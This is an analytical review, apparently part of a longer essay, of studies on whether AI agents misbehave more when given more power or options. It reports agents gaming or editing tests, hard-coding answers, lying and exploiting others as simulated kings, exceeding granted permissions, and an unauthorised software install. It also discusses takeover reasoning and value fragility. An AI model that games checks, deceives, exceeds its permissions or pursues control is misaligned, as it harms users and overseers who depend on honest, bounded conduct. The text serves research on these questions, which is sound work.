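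Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The gap also grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it increased by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that mainly stored the answers to the visible tests.

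Zhao and colleagues also gave the same agents more steps to improve their code against the same visible tests. Like a larger n, more steps widen the search without retraining the model. The typical gap never disappeared, and it grew late in the search for two of the three agents, Codex and Claude Code. The worst gaps often grew too. Keeping the version with the best visible score sometimes prevented a large increase in the typical gap, but for Codex it produced the largest gap of the three strategies tested.

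Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that honestly tries to make two features work together and fails has the same gap as one that cheats, so some of the advantage of stronger models may come from better programming. The gap can also grow without the software getting worse, because the visible score can rise while the hidden score stays the same.

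Other studies that examine cheating more directly also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models hacked less on its programming problems. It found no significant trend over time across all the models and couldn't rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five recent models in text games with deliberate loopholes, is consistent with that possibility, since hacking increased steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but didn't stop it.

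*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less and that a better reward reduced hacking further. The hacking rate was still 11.9 percent with the largest model, a better reward and clean data. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking in its coding environment appeared only above a certain model size, once models had also developed a measurable ability to predict what the flawed evaluator would accept.

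These results are compatible, because capability can help an agent do the task and also help it find a loophole. Many coding tests have a maximum score, and a capable enough agent can reach it by writing good software. Cheating then can't increase its score, though it might save effort. On a harder task that the agent can't do properly, the loophole may be the only way to score well. A reward model's score often has no maximum, so a bad answer can still outscore the best honest one. How reward hacking changes with capability therefore depends on whether the tasks get harder as the models become more capable.

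### What these experiments leave out

All these studies substitute something easier to measure for people's intent. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge learned from Reddit votes and agreed with the votes on 79 percent of new pairs. Nobody knows how well it judged the unusual stories that training later produced. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want. That mismatch could make the losses larger or smaller than the gold scores suggest.

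The tasks are also narrow, and none of these experiments gives an AI authority over real people or institutions. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was before. If the model would write a dangerous answer once in a billion attempts, choosing from 1,000 answers would return it at most once in a million. An AI that gains control of a new system has no such limit, because an action that was impossible before may become the one it always takes.

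Most of the measured losses are mild, such as a worse answer, a delayed simulated driver or software that fails hidden tests. Marklund and colleagues describe most earlier examples of reward hacking as benign and say designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their curves because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but more capable models might be.

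## Experiments and incidents in which AI agents had more authority or reach

Other researchers have varied an AI's authority, either by putting language models in charge of simulated groups or by changing what the models are allowed to do in an otherwise identical task.

Holding office can change a person, so studies of human leaders can't easily separate what they became able to do from what they came to want. Experiments on language models can rule out any lasting change of values. A model's behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the text it is given. Using a model doesn't alter its weights, so researchers can put one copy in a weak position and an identical copy in a strong one.

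A model's objective could still change temporarily. A model learns about its position from a description, which also shapes its behavior. A prompt that begins "you are the king" may widen the model's options and also call up what it has read about kings. The model could then pursue different objectives as a king and as a peasant, with no change to its weights.

### A leader with and without a limit

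Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted an experiment on people in which four players share a pool of money. The people played a single round, but Borah's language models played for up to twelve, which the prompts called months. The pool starts at $120, and each month the players withdraw money in multiples of $3. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, but if they leave less than $12 the pool is gone for good. A player's payoff for the month is

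(own withdrawal)/3 + (money left in the pool)/4

In the first game, the players are equals and each may take up to $30. In the second, a "boss" has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what three workers took. In the third, a "king" also moves last but may take everything that remains. The king has all of the boss's options and more, and the same payoff formula.

Each extra dollar withdrawn earns the leader about 8 cents that month and costs each of the other players 25 cents. A leader that cares only about the current month therefore does best by taking as much as the rules allow. Over twelve months, a leader does better by holding back, because nobody receives anything once the pool is empty.

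The table shows how many months the pool lasted, averaged over five runs, when one model played all four roles.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

On average, the pool lasted 8.23 months under a boss and 4.53 under a king. In Borah's 30 matched pairs of runs, it lasted longer under the boss in 22 and longer under the king in one.

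GPT-4o's pool never collapsed, but its behaviour fits the option-widening argument best. As boss, it took about $5 to $10 a month, then about $28 in the last month. As king, it took about $20 a month, then about $75 in the last month. In its reasoning as king, it wrote that the pool no longer needed to regenerate, so it would maximise its payoff for that month. Taking $75 instead of $30 in the final month gains the leader $3.75 and costs each of the others $11.25. GPT-4o apparently had the same tendency as boss, but the limit kept the damage small.

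GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. Its king withdrew an average of $25.80 in the first month, an amount a boss could also have taken. Much of the difference came from the other players. GPT-5's workers took more than an equal sustainable share in 8 percent of turns under a boss, while its peasants did so in 64 percent of turns under a king. The peasants knew that the king could take everything, and Borah describes their reasoning as defeatist. A leader's power can therefore do harm by changing how everyone else behaves, an effect the five-premise argument doesn't include.

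The collapses also reduced the kings' own earnings. GPT-4o-mini's king took an average of $72.60 in the first month, which ended the game. Yet when Borah asked the six models directly whether taking everything or sustaining the pool would pay more over several months, all of them answered correctly at least 92 percent of the time. A king that empties the pool immediately might be maximising the current month's payoff, the only payoff the prompt defines, but it isn't competently maximising its total payoff. The prompt doesn't tell the king to maximise anything, so we can only guess at its objective.

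Borah tested five more models. As kings, Mistral-Large-3, Grok 4.1 and Gemma-3-27B lost the pool within two months. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept it going for an average of 11.4 months as king, compared with 12 as boss. Gemini 3.1 Flash behaved better with more power. Its leader took 35 percent of the money available to it as boss but only 15 percent as king, and the pool lasted all twelve months in both roles.

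A fourth game let the king announce a false figure for the size of the pool before the peasants chose. Kings from the six main models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 months. The pool didn't collapse detectably sooner than under an honest king, but the king got a larger share of it. Wider options would again produce this result. However, the king's prompt stated that the announcement didn't need to be true, which a model could easily read as a suggestion to lie.

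### Public office, management and control of money

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had models play government institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament. They compared three invented systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal, that differed in how concentrated executive power was, who oversaw it and how the economy was coordinated. A separate language model judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts for rule-breaking and abuse of office. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one clear failure.

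| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that, among models that don't fail every time, the system of government matters more than the choice of model. This is true of Claude and GPT-5-mini, which differ by 21 percentage points averaged over the three systems, while the systems differ by up to 58 points averaged over the two models. But the two smallest Qwen models also fail less than 100 percent of the time in some conditions. Including them reverses the conclusion, because the models then differ by up to 53 points and the systems by up to 31.

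They also suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm institutional restraints, because the Qwen model with 4 billion weights failed in every run. But that model is small and much less capable than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest average failure rate. The Qwen model with 9 billion weights also had fewer severe cases than the smaller one under two of the three systems.

Claude and GPT-5-mini behaved worse outside the socialist system, which had distributed authority and collective oversight. The experiment changed authority and oversight together, so it can't show why. In terms of the five premises, the other systems may have given the agents more ways to do harm, or done less to stop them.

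*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with a clear objective. Five agents each get 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, so a contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.32 to the agent that gave it. The prompt tells agents to maximise their own earnings, which conflicts with the group's interest. In some versions, one agent is a manager who sees every contribution and can fine or reward the others.

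Seyedin and colleagues report that adding a manager made groups of AI agents cooperate more. Groups of Grok agents contributed something in 16 percent of turns without a manager and in 100 percent with one. Qwen groups went from 0 percent to between 56 and 76 percent, although they kept breaking promises. But agents in the groups with managers could also talk to each other, and those in the comparison groups could not. In a separate experiment without managers, talking raised Grok's contribution rate from 4.5 to 95 percent, and Qwen's reached 62 percent, so the managers may have added very little.

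When the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, more models tried to get it by making private deals. Claude and Qwen already offered such deals without a salary. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering them when the job was paid, at rates between 1.4 and 7.2 offers per 100 agent-rounds, while GPT-4o never did. A salary makes the job more attractive without expanding what a manager can do, so the new deals are a response to incentives, not to wider options.

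Weaker oversight had a small effect. When agents couldn't tell who had punished them, the share of broken promises rose from 0 to 2.0 percent for Claude, 2.4 percent for GPT-4o and 4.3 percent for Grok, and stayed at 0 for DeepSeek. Each condition had only five trials, and other results varied widely between experiments. Gemini groups with neither a manager nor communication cooperated 96 percent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another. The framework allows researchers to give managers only the power to punish or only the power to reward, but none of the twelve experiments did so, so they don't directly test whether managers behave worse with more options.

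Complete control over another party's money doesn't by itself make models greedy. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight mostly small or older models play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. People give away about 28 percent on average. The models usually split the money equally, and when they didn't, they gave away more than half more often than less than half, with Qwen the main exception. Larger sums made Gemini more generous, whereas they tend to make people less so.

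The dictator had full control in every condition, so this study can't show the effect of more power. The models also had no instruction to earn money and nothing to spend it on. If a model's objective is to give an answer people will consider fair, a dictator's freedom gives it no reason to do anything else.

### Acting the part of a ruler

Language models have learned from human writing, which includes many stories about greedy kings and corrupt officials. A model told that it is a king may continue such a story, so its conduct could get worse even if its options stayed the same. A developer could fix this kind of role-playing by changing the wording, but if the conduct got worse because the model had more options, the developer would have to limit those options or improve the objective.

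Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, show that status alone can affect how models talk. They had six models play pairs such as a principal and a teacher, in conversations where neither side could do anything except talk. In four of the models, high-status speakers said "I" less and "we" more than low-status speakers, as people in power tend to do. GPT-4.1 used first-person singular pronouns for 1.66 percent of its words as the superior and 2.32 percent as the subordinate.

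The models also followed harmful requests slightly more often when the requests came from a superior. Qwen 2.5 followed 11.5 percent of harmful requests from a superior, compared with 8.1 percent from a subordinate. People of low status tend to adapt their style of speech more than people of high status, but the models showed no significant difference by status.

Borah tried to rule out role-playing by replacing "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" for two models. GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool almost immediately in all five runs, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five. Vedanta and Kumaraguru removed the political labels for GPT-5-mini and found broadly the same failures. These checks make it less likely that the titles caused the results, but they cover only three models.

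They also don't test a king with a $30 limit. Borah's king and boss differ in both title and limit, and only the king's prompt mentions a "sovereign right", so this test would help separate the two explanations. If the king with a $30 limit behaved like the boss, the limit would explain the difference. If it took as much as it was allowed while the boss held back, the title would explain at least part of it.

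Comparing models with people doesn't settle the matter either. In the original experiment, 19 human kings withdrew $18.16 on average. GPT-4o's king took $17.40 in its first month, while GPT-4o-mini's took four times as much. GPT-4o-mini was clearly not copying how people play this game, but it could still have been copying kings in stories, who don't behave like typical experimental subjects.

The measurements also have problems. Vedanta and Kumaraguru checked their judge against human reviewers on 200 segments and found substantial agreement, but in the study by Einwiller and colleagues, each model interpreted its own answers. Vijjini and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether a model had complied with a harmful request. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers 80 percent of the time, which leaves a lot of error for an experiment whose differences were between 2 and 4 percentage points.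 Borah's main results avoid this problem because a program can count withdrawals.

### Changing permissions and tools while the task stays the same

A closer test would keep the task and instructions fixed and change only what the agent can do. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes close to this. It gives coding agents a written specification and tests that contradict it, so passing the tests is a clear proxy that conflicts with the specification. As *EPISTEME* (2026) explains, an agent can't pass every test without violating the specification, so it should say that a test is wrong.

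*ImpossibleBench* compared three levels of access to the tests. When agents couldn't see the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but they also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. When they could read the tests but not change them, their performance on those tasks recovered. Read-only access also stopped Claude Opus 4.1 from editing the tests, its main form of cheating. Other methods still worked, such as writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected. Wider access helped agents do honest work but made more kinds of cheating possible, as the option-widening argument predicts.

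Hiding the tests, however, takes away information as well as authority. In the read-only condition, the scorer also restored any tests the agent had edited, so successful cheating could fall even if agents tried to cheat just as often.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested an agent that had to find eligible recipients and send something to them, removing its safeguards one at a time. Without a limit on its permissions, the agent retrieved data beyond its assigned scope in 11 of 15 runs, but it didn't act on that data as long as its instructions stated the purpose of the task. Once the stated purpose was removed too, the agent tried to send things to ineligible recipients between two and twelve times per run, and a final check blocked every attempt. In this test, the agent with more access attempted forbidden actions only when it also lacked a clear statement of what people wanted. This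 supports the first premise's role in the argument, since power should do less harm when the objective is closer to intent.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models with and without tools that could carry out actions, using the same prompts, policies and sampling settings. Models that fully obeyed the rules when they could only write text could shift to high-risk behaviour once they had tools. Outside safeguards sometimes prevented the harm but not the attempts, so counting only successful violations would make the models look safer than they were. The comparison involves no king or boss, so role-playing is a less likely explanation. However, the study covers only one simulated domain, and we can't tell from a rise in violations whether those violations scored better on the models' objective.

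Better skills can have a similar effect to wider permissions. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents with and without written guidance on how to do ordinary tasks, using five models and three benchmarks. With the guidance, accuracy on harmless requests rose by 10.3 percentage points on average. On harmful requests, unsafe actions rose by 10.3 points and completed harmful tasks by 6.1. The harmful aim came from the user, so the result concerns misuse more than an imperfect objective, but it shows that extra capability can help an agent pursue a harmful aim about as much as a harmless one.

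Agents don't always use the power they have. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks with six tools each. Any of the tools could do the job, but three gave more access than the task needed, such as access to a whole workspace when the agent only needed to read a calendar. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30 percent of cases. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10 percent.

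Temporary faults made agents more likely to choose broad tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Broad tools were always available, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of adding them. Broad tools also completed the task no better than narrow ones, so the agents weren't choosing a higher score at people's expense. The agents' behaviour does suggest that some will use excess authority whenever it seems convenient.

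### Incidents outside the laboratory

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that treated the word "continue" as permission to install software. It moved from changing one project to changing the whole system, then attempted actions reserved for administrators, and never checked whether it was allowed to. The lead researcher noticed and stopped it after 12 minutes. A second AI agent, assigned to oversight, removed one unauthorised package 18 hours later but missed much of the damage, including 107 unauthorised folders. This looks more like a misunderstood instruction than the pursuit of a flawed score, though the agent's broad access let a small misunderstanding cause wider damage.

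Collections of incidents can't easily show whether autonomy makes such problems more likely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) counted 44 incidents in which an agent's access or authority went beyond what the user had originally granted. Of these, 28 involved agents with more autonomy and 16 agents with less. But in another group of 56 incidents, where an agent's behaviour drifted over time, 43 involved agents with less autonomy. Calculating a rate from either count would require knowing how many agents of each kind were in use.

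A hypothetical incident might fit the argument about imperfect objectives more closely than these do if agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's systems to learn how the evaluation scored them. The developers wanted to measure the agents' skill within the evaluation, but the agents sought information about the score, and being able to reach a real company gave them an unintended way to get it.

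Even such an incident would only illustrate the claim, because it would have no comparison case. A test would need to run the same agents, with the same instructions and scoring, in an evaluation where they couldn't reach the outside system. Without that comparison, nobody could tell how much of the agents' conduct came from their wider reach rather than their skill or instructions. The same is true of the agent that installed software without permission. People are also less likely to report on an agent with similar reach that does nothing wrong, so one dramatic case can't show how often extra reach leads to harm.

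## Whether a powerful AI would push its objective to extremes

When Gemini 3.1 Flash played the king in Borah's game, it could have taken everything in the pool but took only 15 percent. An AI doesn't always use the options it has, so the argument's fourth premise, that the AI finds harmful high-scoring options and chooses them, needs separate support. People who expect very capable AI to do this usually rely on value fragility, the claim that two slightly different sets of values, each pursued very hard, lead to outcomes that are bad by the other's standard.

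### Two claims inside value fragility

The idea comes from Yudkowsky, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines it in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky thinks human values have several parts, and that losing even one could make the future worthless. People who never felt boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. People who didn't care about contact with reality might spend their lives in machines that fed them pleasant illusions. A future without consciousness might appear to flourish but have nobody in it to enjoy anything. Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, pointed out that these are fairly specific kinds of slight difference. Each example removes an entire part of what people value, so it is little evidence about an AI that has every part but gets some of them slightly wrong.

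Carlsmith applies the claim to any two agents, not just to people and AI. He separates it from a second claim, that real AI systems will optimize that intensely. The first claim belongs with the argument's third premise because it concerns what the extreme options contain, and the second is the strongest version of the fourth premise.

Even the first claim has exceptions. An AI that makes as many paperclips as possible also satisfies someone who wants at least one paperclip. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might not mind a universe of only paperclips or rocks. And an AI that gives some weight to what people want, as well as to its own odd goals, could leave them a lot, particularly if its own goals take few resources to satisfy.

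The word "slightly" also needs care. Suppose U and V use the same scale and never differ by more than ε on any option. Let x be the option with the highest U and y the option with the highest V. Then

V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε

so people lose at most 2ε when the AI picks x instead of y. On a 100-point scale with errors of at most 1 point, the loss can't exceed 2 points, however powerful the AI becomes. Ruin requires an objective that is badly wrong somewhere, even if it is nearly right everywhere people have looked.

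Value fragility assumes that such places exist and that an extreme search ends up in them. As Carlsmith describes the reasoning, the slightly wrong values and the right ones agree within a small search space but disagree in a vastly larger one. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong values is then no better, by the right values, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to most people. Thomas and Kwa's theorem has this form, but it requires heavy-tailed errors. Carlsmith says the argument needs a fuller account of when and why the two sets of values stop agreeing, and the results in earlier sections provide one only for particular models.

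How much optimization counts as extreme depends on how close the AI's values are to human values. An AI that wanted paperclips would create little of what people want even if it pursued them half-heartedly, because paperclips are far from what people value. Values closer to ours would agree with them in ordinary cases. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then separate, with one ending in Richmond and another in Warm Springs. The choice of line matters only to passengers who stay on after the lines separate.

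### Agents that don't search for the highest score

Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, argues in *Alignment allows nonrobust decision influences* that an agent's values guide its search for plans and are not a target for the search to exploit. He rejects the view that a well-designed AI would search all possible plans for the one with the highest score.

In Turner's example, one schoolchild cares about his mother judging that he works hard, and another cares about working hard. The first has a reason to look for ways to fool his mother, and if he is clever enough he'll find some. The second thinks of a few plans, such as leaving a conversation about video games so that he can concentrate in maths, and picks one that leads to more work. He isn't looking for plans that merely seem like hard work, and if he noticed that he was fooling himself, he would want to stop. Turner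 concludes that because nobody is searching hard for weak points in the second child's values, those values don't have to withstand such a search.

One reply is that the mother might fail to give her son the right value. He might come to love difficulty instead, enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. He wouldn't be deceiving anyone, but he would be using all his intelligence to pursue the wrong goal. Similarly, developers who wanted an AI to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds. Considering only three plans wouldn't help either, since some earlier process had to select those three.

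Turner thinks values can be imperfect without such results. If one person is obsessed with pink diamonds and another with white ones, both will make diamonds, however capable they become. The argument seems to hold for a mistake about color but not for one that replaces diamonds with pictures of diamonds, so the dispute is about which kind of mistake training tends to produce.

Turner's distinction weakens some of the evidence. Best-of-n sampling is the design he warns against, so the decline that Gao and colleagues measured may not occur in an AI that has learned values of its own. But the basic argument doesn't require a search through all possible plans, since the hospital's AI harmed patients by preferring the worst of only three options.

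### Consistent and erratic failures

An AI that fails differently every time isn't pushing any objective to an extreme. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of this kind. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between an AI's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. If an AI always lands 3 units above a target, its bias² is 9 and its variance is 0. If a second AI lands 3 above half the time and 3 below the other half, its average is right, so its bias² is 0 and its variance is 9. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first AI and 1 for the second.

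Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including exam questions, coding and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which alone could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were still more erratic, with similar accuracy.

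Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it steadily. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

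RobertM, a LessWrong writer, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure can't support this conclusion. It would rate a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one in a million as extremely incoherent, even though that model would hardly ever go wrong, and would rate a broken model that always gave the same answer as perfectly coherent. RobertM also read the results on size differently, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments leave room for other conclusions. One of the researchers replied that the team agreed with some of RobertM's points, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the measure, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

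In their paper's discussion section, Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. They believe their tasks had almost none of the second part, since an exam question has a right answer. They worry that if the objective were badly specified, the second part would come to dominate as the model became more capable, because its other errors would shrink. Their experiments therefore mostly leave out the case this argument is about, a powerful AI with an imperfect objective, but what they expect in that case agrees with the argument.

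Erratic behaviour also doesn't cancel out growing ability. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the paper, had earlier suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, an AI whose total capability grew tenfold while its coherent fraction halved would become five times as effective.

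Variance can even help push an imperfect objective to extremes. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest proxy score, so it has no effect when a model always gives the same answer, but it consistently selects for high scores when the answers vary. By contrast, when Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging would therefore make an AI with a wrong objective more reliably wrong, although they note that an agent usually can't average its actions in the world because it can't undo one and try again.

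### Objectives that judge actions

An AI might also decline an extreme option because it objects to the means. People sometimes keep promises even when doing so is against their interests, and an AI could likewise have an objective that makes it treat lying or seizing control as bad in itself, whatever the results. Bales (2024) mentions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that rewards during training might give AI systems such restrictions, although he doesn't rely on this.

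How well such a restriction holds up as the AI gains power depends on its form. A finite penalty fails once breaking the restriction beats the best permitted option by more than the penalty. Suppose the hospital's AI treats tightening the referral rule as wrong, and counts the wrong as equal to 20 extra days of waiting. Tightening the rule then counts as 26 days rather than 6, so the AI moves staff instead, which counts as 24. But if the AI gained the authority to tighten the rule much further and cut the wait to 2 days, this would count as 22, and the AI would do it.

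An absolute ban doesn't fail in this way, but it covers only the actions it describes. The AI could leave the referral rule alone and make the referral form so long that doctors give up. Carlsmith similarly argues that an extremely capable AI would have so many routes to control that it could probably find one its restrictions allowed. He also thinks a good enough AI might object to nearly every kind of takeover, because taking control would conflict with its concern for fairness or pluralism. This broad aversion would leave fewer gaps than a list of forbidden acts, but developers would have to instil it correctly.

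### Goals that modest resources can satisfy

With many goals, additional resources are not always worth as much as earlier ones. The usual example of a dangerous AI, one that makes as many paperclips as it can, rests on the assumption that they are. Bales compares two trading systems. One aims to make money, with no limit on how much or when. The other aims to advise on a single trade within the next minute, and has little use for power beyond that minute. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals of the first kind.

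A goal can also be easy to satisfy almost completely. Suppose an AI can get a fraction s of everything it wants by cooperating with people. Seizing control would give it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If p is the chance of success and the AI maximizes its expected satisfaction, the attempt is worthwhile only if

p > s

With s at 0.99, the AI needs a better than 99 percent chance of success to attempt a takeover, whereas with s at 0.1 anything above 10 percent is enough. Easily satisfied goals therefore make an AI much more cautious when the outcome is uncertain. But more power raises p, and an AI that would succeed 99.9 percent of the time would make the attempt even to gain the last 1 percent. Carlsmith notes that when success is this likely, value fragility hardly affects whether an AI takes over, though it may still affect what happens afterwards. Fragility matters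 more when success is uncertain, because it also affects how the AI values a future run by people. If that future would look nearly worthless to the AI, s is low and the AI has more to gain from taking control.

Some developers might deliberately raise s by giving an AI the things it wants that they can easily provide. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares this to a government making sure its citizens can meet their basic needs. The main drawback, according to the essay, is that citizens who oppose the government have more time to organise a rebellion when they don't have to struggle for food. Similarly, an AI that also wanted to disempower its developers could concentrate on that once its other wants were met.

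A goal with a limit isn't always a safe one, either. If the hospital asked for an average wait below 25 days, moving staff would be enough, though the AI would have no particular reason to prefer it to tightening the rule. If the hospital asked for a wait below 10 days, only tightening the rule would do. A limited goal removes the pull towards extremes beyond the target, but the target itself may be in a bad place. (Designers can also build systems that deliberately stop short of the maximum.)

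### Almost the right concepts

Carlsmith suggests replacing the paperclip maker with an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before it behaved very differently from one with the right concepts. As long as the AI considers only ordinary actions, the two might behave almost identically.

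Suppose an AI's idea of honesty allows statements that are literally true but misleading. This will almost never matter if the AI answers questions about train times. But if it writes a company's reports to investors and can choose which facts go into them, it could mislead people every quarter without violating its idea of honesty. The flaw is the same in both jobs, but the second gives the AI far more opportunities to act on it. Other flaws, such as an idea of helpfulness that slightly favours short replies, might stay harmless at any level of power.

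Someone who makes this objection therefore accepts that search and options matter, but disputes how far an AI can go before trouble starts. The objection is a good reason to doubt that every slightly wrong objective leads to disaster at the levels of power people are likely to give an AI. It is much less reassuring about an AI with almost unlimited power, because nobody has checked what the AI's concepts imply in situations that have never arisen.

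### Understanding what people want, and asking

A more capable AI should also understand people better. The hospital's AI might know that the director wants healthy patients and would hate the new referral rule. But this knowledge won't change what it does if its objective is still to shorten the average wait. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, explains that reality corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. If an AI has a false belief about bridges, the one it builds falls down, but it can pursue a bad goal successfully and receive no sign that anything is wrong.

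Bales lists some ways to avoid this problem. Progress with language models might make it easier to give AI systems good goals, since developers could express those goals in words the systems already understand. An AI able to reflect on reasons might also come to care about human flourishing. The first seems more promising because it lets developers use what the AI already understands. The second requires reflection to lead to human concerns in particular, and Yudkowsky argues that many different sets of goals can survive reflection equally well.

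An AI could also be designed to ask when it isn't sure. Suppose it really does aim to benefit patients, and it is considering a new rule whose benefit to them would be either +9 or −12. Moving staff instead would certainly bring +6. If the AI thinks the rule has an 80 percent chance of being good, adopting it has an expected benefit of 4.8. Asking a director who knows the answer, and moving staff if the answer is no, has an expected benefit of 8.4, which is 3.6 more than adopting the rule without checking. If the AI is 99 percent sure, asking gains only 0.18, and a small loss from delay would be enough to stop it asking.

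Deferring out of uncertainty works best in an AI that recognizes how little it knows. An AI that is confident and wrong asks too rarely, and one with a fixed objective has no uncertainty about its goal to ask about. Designers could instead try to make an AI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction even when it is sure of itself. People could then tolerate larger errors in its values, because they could stop it after a bad choice. But an AI that merely wants approval is trying to look good to people, which gives it a reason to influence their judgment.

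### Whether the same argument condemns people

If tiny differences in values are ruinous under extreme optimization, then optimizing for another person's values might be ruinous too. Carlsmith points out that the argument for value fragility sets no minimum size for a ruinous difference. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of repeated bliss or of experience machines, two futures Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians mainly want to prevent suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but at the extreme classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one.

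Carlsmith calls the idea that people would converge on the same values if they thought long enough a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. People share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, but this doesn't show that their values are similar enough to remain compatible under extreme optimization. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and an egoist named Bob has no reason to be happy with a universe arranged for Sally. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning leads each person to trust only the values they hold at this moment, since even reading a book might change them slightly. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he thinks many people would use enormous power far better than a paperclip maximizer would.

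The economist Robin Hanson asks whether future humans will also have values unlike ours, which suggests that the usual argument treats AI as uniquely alien without good reason. People on Yudkowsky's side respond with frustration, because they expect AI to kill everyone and see quarrels over whose values it should serve as a distraction. Carlsmith concludes that the problem looks more like one of the balance of power than one of values. People with different values have been able to live together partly because checks and balances have kept them from gaining total control over one another.

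The symmetry counts against the strongest version of value fragility, the claim that any difference in values is ruinous. If people with somewhat different values could safely hold extreme power, some differences are harmless, and some of the differences between people and AI might be too. We can't settle this from history, because no ruler has ever been able to rearrange the whole world to suit an exact set of values.

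The symmetry leaves the ordinary version of the fourth premise intact and extends it to human rulers. The proof about wider options doesn't depend on the agent being an AI, so it applies equally to the leader in Bendahan and colleagues' model. The argument for limiting an AI's power is therefore an argument for limiting anyone's, and stricter limits on AI have to be justified by larger differences in values or by greater power. It would be odd to conclude that AI needs fewer limits because human dictators are dangerous too.

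### Several powerful AIs

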